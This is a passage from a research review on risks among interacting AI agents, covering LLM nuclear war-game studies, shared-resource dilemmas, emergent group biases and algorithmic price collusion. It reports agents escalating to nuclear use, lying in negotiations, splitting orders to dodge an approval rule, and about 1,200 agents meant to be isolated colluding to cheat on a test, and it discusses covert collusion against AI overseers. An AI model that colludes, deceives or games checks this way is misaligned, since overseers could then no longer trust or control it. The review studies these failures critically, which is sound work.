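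The simulation also helped the models track reputations. It showed each model its opponent's last five announcements next to the opponent's actions, and marked each action as either matching the announcement or escalating beyond it. Some of the models' apparent insight came from their briefings. GPT-5.2 judged that Gemini's leader was prone to dramatic gestures and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, but its intelligence report had used the same words. When Gemini called its own style "intuitive with bravado", it was quoting the description of the character it was playing. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they worked out these profiles themselves.

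One problem with the figures on honesty is the timing of the announcements. According to the detailed description of the procedure, a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action, though another passage in the appendix implies that it saw the announcement sooner. If the detailed description is correct, a false announcement could damage or build a reputation, but it couldn't mislead anybody about the move it described.

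The other problem is that the options are unevenly spaced on the scale. An action counted as matching the announcement if it was within 50 points of it. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, so a model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as matching. Most nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so almost any change of plan counts as a mismatch. Payne reports that Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels and exceeded them 60% to 70% of the time at higher ones. If he used the same 50-point rule for these figures, some of that contrast comes from the scale.

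A bigger objection is that the rules rewarded escalation. Territory went to the side that escalated more, and no rule let the two sides settle. A concession therefore lost territory and gained nothing, which may fully explain why no model made one. Payne considers two other explanations: that training leaves models unable to concede, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

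The rules even favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities counted as 350 instead of 850 when the simulation divided up territory, so a limited nuclear strike, which counted as 450, gained more ground. The models never saw these numbers and may not have known this, but it affected who won.

Fearon's bargaining range exists only because both sides lose something by fighting. In Payne's game, any territory one side gained was lost by the other, and nuclear war mainly wore down both armies. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic war on the same turn. A model that used nuclear weapons under these rules may have been playing the game well, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would weigh millions of deaths.

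Some scenarios also explicitly pushed the models towards nuclear war. One included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another "all options must be considered". Both had deadlines, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, as Payne acknowledges. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents when it had a deadline. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, and five of its eight with one were against Gemini. Still, it won all four of its games in the two deadline scenarios that didn't threaten its country's survival, which suggests that time pressure mattered.

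With so few games, the split could also be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's record would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Payne's claim that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict has even less evidence. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and finished their game in seven turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible and stayed at peace for 40.

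### Changing what a model reflects on

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, come closest to making the missing comparison. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed fewer than 50 words of the roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran each version ten times.

| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
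|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Reminder that adversaries may feel threatened or misread actions, with advice to signal clearly | not given | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals against unwanted adversary responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Less random output | 3.33 | 48% |

Of these changes, the reminder comes closest to testing theory of mind, since it mostly describes how an adversary might see things, though it also advises the model to make its intentions clear. It had hardly any effect in this game. Telling the model to aim for de-escalation had a large effect, and so did making its output less random, which doesn't involve understanding opponents.

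But Mistral-7B may have been too weak to use the reminder, and a stronger model might benefit more from it. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives, so they can't tell whether restraint made those countries less successful.

### Single decisions in GT-HarmBench

War games mix many influences. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the structure of a conflict by reducing it to one decision with two options for each side. Its 1,535 scenarios turn recognised AI risks into standard games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

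In tests of 15 models, mostly with each playing a copy of itself, the two players' choices produced the highest total payoff 61% of the time overall.

| Game | What makes it difficult | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more whatever the other does | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
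| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if both do it | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% |

The few remaining scenarios were easy ones with no conflict, included as a check. More capable models didn't reliably do better. The older GPT-4o scored 76% overall, while GPT-5.2 scored 63%. Pairs of different models did about 6 percentage points worse than pairs of the same model.

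GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both used nuclear weapons freely in Payne's tournament, yet each reached the best joint outcome 91% of the time in Chicken, a game in which two stubborn players bring disaster on themselves. The comparison is loose, because each Chicken game was a single decision and Payne's games were long. Still, the results fit the idea that his models escalated partly because his rules penalized escalation only lightly.

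The way the games were presented also affected how the models played. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by about 11 points. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the numbers, the models played the self-interested strategy about 91% of the time. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered scores by about 10 points, so some of the models' apparent skill at predicting a partner's choice came from a habit of picking the first option.

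Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models by adding text to the prompt. A trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Messages and binding contracts helped a little overall, but they made outcomes worse in Chicken, where models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

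A sensible driver with reliable information about the other does the same, but as in the earlier example of Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will crash. Knowing the other side's intentions made things worse here because each side acted as if only it had this knowledge.

GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, checked their quality and was one of the models tested, though two people who sorted a sample of 30 scenarios by game agreed on 26. The benchmark also measures only whether models start a conflict, not whether they escalate it, because each scenario asks for a single decision and escalation takes a series of moves.

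### From simulations to advice

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it command an army. For that use, the results need to hold up when the same crisis is worded differently, and often they don't. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis, or rerunning the same prompt, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English, and the benchmark paper reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

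Newer models can have the same weakness. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians when the strike would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 cases when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. This was an informal test published on a personal website, and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show the same pattern. Still, a model whose advice depends on which countries are named would be a poor guide to how a real rival will behave.

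Few studies compare models with human players. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than experts, but they reported mixed results. No people played Payne's own game. He calls its rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the historical record comes from leaders facing real wars. Human experts playing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often.

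In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict these models are premature, since governments will use them anyway and simple changes to a prompt reduce escalation. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that for now such games are useful for exposing faults in the models. Matlin's position fits the evidence better, because if fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, an adviser's prompt could also raise it without anyone noticing.

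Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the risk. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents the nuclear benchmark, states that AI should not make nuclear decisions and that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up a crisis and overwhelm them with information. None of the experiments described here tested this, because none had a person making the decision with a model's advice.

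## Collective misalignment and collusion

Agents can harm the people they serve even when they aren't in conflict with each other. Collective misalignment, in which a group of agents produces outcomes its principals don't want, covers three problems with different causes.

In a social dilemma, each agent makes a reasonable choice for its own principal, but the choices add up to a bad result for everyone, as when each boat on a lake takes a few extra fish and together they catch more than the lake can replace. A group bias is a preference that agents develop by interacting, though none of them shows it alone. Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party or the agents' own principals. These problems can need opposite remedies. More trust would help the boats limit their catch, but sellers who fix prices would do less damage if they trusted each other less.

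### Why aligned agents can make a misaligned group

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that making each agent safe does not make a group of them safe. They reason from game theory that the best choice for an agent acting alone can leave everyone, including that agent, worse off when others are also choosing. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that agents aligned with their principals can cause disasters of any size, however similar their objectives are.

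One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose a town has 40 tables, 20 households want to eat out, and each assistant tries to book three tables. The first 13 assistants take 39 tables and the next one gets the last. The other six households get no table, even though 26 of the booked tables go unused. Each assistant did what its household wanted, so testing a single assistant would not have revealed the problem.

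The argument depends on defining an aligned agent as one that serves only its own principal. Hammond and colleagues use this narrow definition, but they note that some writers also require the agent's behaviour to be good more broadly. An assistant aligned in the broader sense might book only one table, but its user would then have fewer options than the neighbours and might switch to a pushier assistant.

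It also assumes that the principals want different things. If one company owns all the agents and gives them the same objective, the social dilemma disappears, but miscoordination can remain, as it did between the two simulated drivers who had learned to pull over to opposite sides. Finally, it assumes that nothing holds the agents to a better arrangement. For example, a restaurant that charged for missed bookings would give every assistant a reason to book less.

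The argument correctly shows that groups of aligned agents can fail, but not how often they will. People face the same dilemmas with each other, but AI may reduce the effort involved. Few people would telephone every restaurant in town, whereas an AI agent could do so easily.

Anwar and colleagues also raise a concern that doesn't depend on conflicting interests. Many agents run on the same or similar underlying models, so they may all fail in the same way at once.

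### Sharing a lake

Researchers often study social dilemmas with a shared resource that grows back. In the version used by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each player can be restrained or greedy in each of 20 rounds. With four players, a restrained one takes an eighth of the remaining stock and a greedy one takes a quarter. The stock starts at 16 units, and if everyone is restrained it recovers fully after each round. Working through their growth rule for players who never change their behaviour gives these totals:

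| Greedy players | Total for each greedy player | Total for each restrained player |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| One | 46.1 | 23.1 |
| Two | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Three | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Four | 4 | – |

A player who expects the other three to hold back does better by being greedy, getting 46 units instead of 40. A player who expects one of the others to be greedy does better by holding back, getting 23 units instead of 12.5. The game therefore resembles Chicken, and it fails in the same way when all four players expect the others to hold back. All four are then greedy, and each gets 4 units.

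In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models that couldn't reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. Newer models have replaced all of these, but researchers still use the test.

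*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, without letting them communicate. It varied what each agent had to think about before harvesting. Survival in the table is the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, so these figures aren't comparable with the 54% above.

| What the agent had to do first | Survival |
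|---|---|
| Infer the others' intentions and plan an action that fits with them | 16.4% |
| Choose the most useful action, with no model of the others | 26.5% |
| Predict the others' next actions and make the best reply | 32.2% |
| Form and test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 46.5% |
| Reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention | 59.2% |
| Work out from the situation how the group should divide the resource | 85.2% |

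Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent has a reason to harvest first if it predicts that the others will harvest. This explanation is incomplete, because two of the three methods that modelled the other agents lasted longer than the one that didn't. But all three did much worse than Yuan and colleagues' own method, which asks each agent what the group needs instead of what the others will do. That method worked almost as well (81.5%) when the agents couldn't see each other's past actions.

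That method depends on agents thinking alike. Five copies of one model can each work out the same division of the lake and take their own part. Agents from different companies might each calculate a different fair share, as in the commitment problems described earlier.

Willis and colleagues tested what happens when users choose their agents' attitudes. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn them into code. The prompts told the models to be selfish, or something similar, for half the strategies and collective-minded for the other half. The games were the shared resource game, a public goods game where contributions are doubled and divided equally, and a collective risk game where at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster.

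They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. After each set of games, every user compared earnings with a randomly chosen other user, and was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The table shows the group's total earnings after 2,000 repetitions, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), and the share of users whose agents were still collective-minded.

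| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish agents tend to earn more than the collective-minded agents they play with, so users adopt selfish agents too, and everyone ends up earning less. Small groups resist this better because some of them happen to contain only collective-minded agents and do very well.

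Part of the difference comes from the games. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of 4 but a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Any self-interested player, human or AI, would contribute less in the larger group. These failures didn't require theory of mind, because the agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

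Agents that aim to benefit the group can still misjudge what it needs. When every strategy was collective-minded and written by Gemini, groups of 64 reached only about 50% in the shared resource game.

Letting agents make their own rules doesn't reliably help. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents propose laws, write them as short programs and vote on them. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. More reasoning before each decision helped only partly. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes another test, in which agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. Models built for reasoning punished and contributed less than the others.

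### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can develop a bias even if none of its members are selfish. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a larger group.

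With each of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama), the whole group settled on a single letter. For three of the models, this took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

If the agents had no preference, each letter should have won equally often, but some won much more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents with no history showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choices, so the bias came from how the agents responded to their history.

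A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how the imbalance develops. In its first encounter, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically consistent with an even split. After one encounter, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't, and the average was still close to even. The imbalance appeared in the third encounter. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose M 54.9% of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would choose M 45.1% of the time after the reverse history, but it chose M 84.8% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in the third encounter, and each match on M made the next one more likely.

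Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have encountered such games in their training data. When they showed the same rules to 14 models, most recognised that this was a coordination game and that a player should repeat a successful choice, and in many cases they predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing a known result instead of developing a convention.

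In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that knowing the game doesn't tell a model which letter will win. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful letter would have made it harder for the group to agree, because different pairs start with different letters.

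The objection seems fair about the agreement, but it doesn't explain the bias, because nothing in the literature on coordination games recommends M over Q. The models' answers also suggest that the bias doesn't come from agents modelling the group, since an agent that predicts what its next partner will do from the last five encounters is reasoning at order 0.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents, which always played the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention. The share ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had settled on. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Someone who wanted to change how a large group of agents behaves might therefore need to control very few of them.

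### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this work to much larger groups and to words with social meaning. An agent that remembers up to five encounters with two possible words can have 1,365 histories. For each history, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word, then used those probabilities to run the simulations. In checks, the results closely matched those of simulations that used the models directly.

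The experiments tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where single agents had none, and sometimes reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

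Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", and the chance that a group would settle on "African" rose with its size:

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Luck decides the outcome in a small group, because one or two early matches can settle it. In a large group, luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond prevails. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the chance of getting a majority of heads is 57% in 3 tosses, 84% in 101 tosses and 99.9% in 1,001 tosses. The comparison is loose because agents, unlike coin tosses, influence each other.

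The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the word pair. A developer who tests one agent, or even ten, may miss a bias that would be certain to appear in a group of a thousand. Two of the word pairs never produced agreement in large groups of Llama agents.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. A group that settles on "African" in a word-matching game hasn't harmed anyone. That outcome would be collective misalignment in this report's sense only if the agents' principals cared about the choice. Nobody has yet shown that the same gap appears when agents make consequential decisions, such as whom to hire.

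### When collusion pays

Colluding firms have an incentive to cheat that players in the naming game don't have. Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product and agree to charge the price a monopolist would. Together they earn the monopoly profit $\Pi$ in each period, so each gets $\Pi/n$. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost $\Pi$ for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit afterwards.

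Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which is how much a firm values a dollar of profit in the next period compared with a dollar now. It falls if the firm is impatient or the market might disappear. Keeping the agreement earns $\Pi/n$ in every period, and collusion pays when

$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\Pi, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

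The firm must also believe the others will react. If it thinks they will retaliate only with probability $r$, and otherwise carry on as before, collusion pays when

$$r \ge \frac{(n-1)(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

| Firms | Lowest discount factor at which collusion pays | Lowest chance of retaliation at which it pays, if $\delta = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 21% |
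| 10 | 0.9 | 47% |

Collusion is therefore easiest between a few patient firms. It also requires them to detect price cuts quickly. If the others take $T$ periods to notice a price cut, the firm that made it earns the whole profit during that time, and the condition becomes $\delta^T \ge 1-1/n$. With a discount factor of 0.95, collusion is sustainable with a delay of up to 13 periods for two firms, but only 4 for five firms. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes the delay very short.

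A firm in this position needs to believe that the others will keep their prices up if it does and cut them if it doesn't. It can form both beliefs from past behaviour. The threat of a price war is believable because once the others price at cost, a firm can't earn anything by charging more, so it loses nothing by matching them.

Starting an agreement takes more insight than keeping one. A firm that raises its price first loses its customers unless the others follow, so it has to judge whether they will understand the increase and expect it to last. Agents that can talk to each other can propose a price instead, as several did in the vending-machine games.

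### Pricing programs that don't model minds

Very simple programs can collude without holding any of these beliefs. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which independent pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, raises the score when that choice earns well, and mostly picks the price with the highest score.

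If the situation includes the rivals' last prices, a program can learn scores that favor answering a low price with another low price. A rival that tries undercutting then earns less and learns to stop. Collusion does not require theory of mind, because these scores can play the role that beliefs play in the argument above without any program representing what another expects.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, however. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some programs charge too much because they haven't tried enough alternatives, not because they have learned to punish rivals. Hammond and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two simple pricing bots reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, which didn't increase either seller's profits.

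The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. In a 2020 working paper reported by Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to collude. Better demand prediction could also raise margins, but the larger increase with two stations fits the point above that collusion is easiest with the fewest sellers. These programs were much simpler than today's language models.

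### Language models in markets, and a remedy

Language models can collude in a market without exchanging messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which models ran competing firms that sold several products. The models decided how much of each product to sell, and each product's price fell as the total quantity sold rose. Over time they divided the market, with each firm specialising in different products.

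Firms can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing. In an invented example, two firms sell two products that cost nothing to make, and each product's price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units sold. If both firms compete in both products, each firm sells 4 units of each at $4 and earns $32 in total. If each firm takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at $6 and earns $36. Buyers then pay 50% more and get 6 units of each product instead of 8.

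Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated this experiment with six pairings of models, three of them with the same model on both sides. They tested two remedies, a written ban on collusion in the prompt and a public set of rules with penalties. A separate program checked the market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. Each condition had 90 runs.

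Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs with no remedy (45 runs) and 5.6% of the runs with enforced rules (5 runs). The average collusion severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

We would expect this from the condition for collusion, because a ban without penalties leaves the profits from colluding unchanged. Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.9 and each expects a fine in every period in which it colludes. Once the expected fine exceeds 40% of the monopoly profit, undercutting is more profitable than colluding. Still, some models respond to rules or scruples without a fine, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it kept rejecting price pacts in the vending-machine games.

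The result is encouraging, but it comes from the framework's own designers and from markets with only two firms. Both the enforcement and the main measure of success relied on public market results, so firms that found a less visible way to collude could have escaped the penalties and still scored well. Real regulators would also have to decide what counts as an offence. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover collusion by AI systems, especially where nobody intended it and the systems never communicated.

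Collusion may also involve more than rival sellers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and the sellers on them separately learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in AI shopping agents. This harmed customers, although the platforms and sellers had never made an agreement.

### Collusion against overseers

Colluding sellers are tempted to undercut each other, which protects buyers, but agents that want the same thing have no such temptation. They don't need patience or the threat of a price war to keep cooperating. Hammond and colleagues count it as collusion when agents with compatible goals cooperate in ways their principals don't want. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to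 be isolated from one another cooperated to cheat on a test.

Collusion between AI agents would undermine safety methods in which one AI checks another, and the agents could make it harder to detect by communicating covertly.

Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by giving the systems different objectives, training data and designs, and by limiting how they communicate. Hammond and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has tested whether these safety schemes withstand collusion. The market experiments suggest that developers could also reward the checker for reporting the other system. This would restore the incentive to defect that makes price-fixing unstable, provided the reward is worth more to the checker than colluding.

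## Whether better theory of mind makes these failures worse

A reward for reporting collusion works on an overseer's incentives. The three dangers that Nguyen names depend more on ability. His survey doesn't set out step by step why better theory of mind would make them worse, but the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Language models will get better at modelling other agents.
2. Agents built on them will meet in mixed-motive settings.
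3. In those settings, a better model of the other side gives an agent more power to exploit, threaten and collude.
4. Defence and cooperation will not improve enough to make up for this.

If all four claims are true, better theory of mind leads to more harm. Simple pricing programs can already collude without theory of mind, so the argument needs evidence that theory of mind adds to these failures.

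### Testing the premises

Nguyen expects models' theory of mind to improve because larger models and better prompts have already raised scores on theory of mind tests. He thinks new architectures, longer reasoning and better supporting software could raise them further. But test scores may be a poor guide to how models behave in live interactions. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents from two model families hold 160 negotiations over five issues, in scenarios such as a job offer. Each agent had a private table of what every outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

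The agents reached agreement 96% of the time, but the average deal wasted 20.5% of the points the two sides could have had between them. A deal picked at random from those both would accept wasted 24.1%. On the issue where their interests matched, the agents found the best outcome in 23.4% of deals, no better than picking at random. When the researchers asked the agents what their partner cared about most, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

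Models got some of those answers right by assuming that the partner's priorities matched their own. Li and colleagues also showed the transcripts to a model that hadn't taken part in the negotiations, and varied only that model's own point table. It identified the negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 52% of the time when the priorities in its table were reversed.

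This is a strong objection to the claim that agents already understand each other well, but a weak objection to the forecast that they will. Scores on tests of reasoning about others' beliefs have risen sharply since 2023, and the best models now spot a simple opponent's habits sooner than people do.

Some AI agents already meet in mixed-motive settings. Anthropic's employees, for example, have had theirs haggle with each other. Agents inside a single organisation can also have conflicting goals, because departments set their own targets even when the organisation could give every agent the same one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example of a retailer with a stock agent that must keep products available and a cash agent that must avoid tying up money in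 stock. The stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into batches of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

The claim that better modelling brings more power is easier to dispute, because an agent may have an advantage and fail to use it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested bargaining between agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, when one side knew more than the other. The informed agents were systematically dishonest and the uninformed agents were a little too trusting, yet lying did not get the informed agents better deals. The uninformed agents anchored on their prior expectations and did better than game theory predicts.

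However, knowing more about the goods is different from knowing more about the other party. A seller that understood how its buyer was anchoring could have planned around it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that older OpenAI models barely tried to learn about the other side. Listening and probing featured in 30% of the strategies people used and under 5% of the models'. Some models, o4-mini above all, still lied about their alternatives to a deal. Because they did so while knowing little about their targets, these results may understate what agents that understood their targets better could do.

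That leaves the premise that defence and cooperation won't keep up, which I think carries most of the argument's weight.

Suppose two sides could make a deal worth 100 points in total, but they model each other poorly, so they waste 20 points and get 40 each. If both learn to model each other well, they could get 50 each. If only one learns, it might find the 100-point deal and keep 60 points. The other side still gets 40, so it has lost nothing by the baseline used earlier for exploitation.

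But an agent that can judge how little the other side would accept has no reason to leave the other side 40. If the other side would walk away only below 30, the better modeller can keep 70. In a zero-sum setting, everything the better modeller gains comes from its opponent. The defences described earlier limit what a deceiver can take but don't reduce it to nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger when one side improves and the other doesn't.

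### Understanding others as a basis of cooperation

Researchers in cooperative AI see theory of mind mainly as something agents lack. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) treats understanding others as one of the foundations of cooperation, along with communication, commitment and institutions. On this view, agents that can't tell what others know, want or will do next miss most of the benefits of cooperating.

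Reid and colleagues list "deficient theory of mind" as one of six ways a group of agents can fail. An agent may not share a crucial fact because it doesn't realise others lack it, or may not know whom to ask for help. In one of their invented examples, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles and tells two other agents. The stock agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and demand collapses just as the stock arrives. Either agent could have prevented this by considering what the other would do with the forecast, but a rule requiring them to consult each other would also have worked.

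The guide covers only agents under one organisation's control and focuses more on what agents can't do than on deception. It also warns that the risk from mixed motives grows as agents get better at pursuing their own objectives. Its position is therefore compatible with Nguyen's, because better understanding can fix a failure in one setting and increase a danger in another.

Street describes mixed evidence on people. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and people cooperate more than other primates, whose theory of mind is weaker. But studies of school bullying found that ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the victims' defenders.

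These findings fit the simple idea that theory of mind helps people do whatever they already want to do to each other. They don't show that it makes anyone kinder or crueller, because children also gain self-control as they grow, people differ from other primates in many ways, and a child may become a bully for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

### Rules that make the partner's mind irrelevant

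Others think that incentives and rules matter more than how well agents read each other. Suppose the players in the single-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier can sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 3 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

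Once both players have signed the contract, cooperating earns a player 1 point more than defecting if the other cooperates and 2 points more if the other defects. Predicting the other player's move doesn't help with or without the contract, but with it each player gets 3 points instead of 1.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts and other rules on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

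| Rule added to the game | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, with a record of its recent games | 0.32 | – |
| The same, plus records of its earlier partners' games | 0.23 | – |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

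These effects are large, but giving the models longer histories of their partners did not increase them. Payoffs were lower with the longer histories, though the margins of error overlap.

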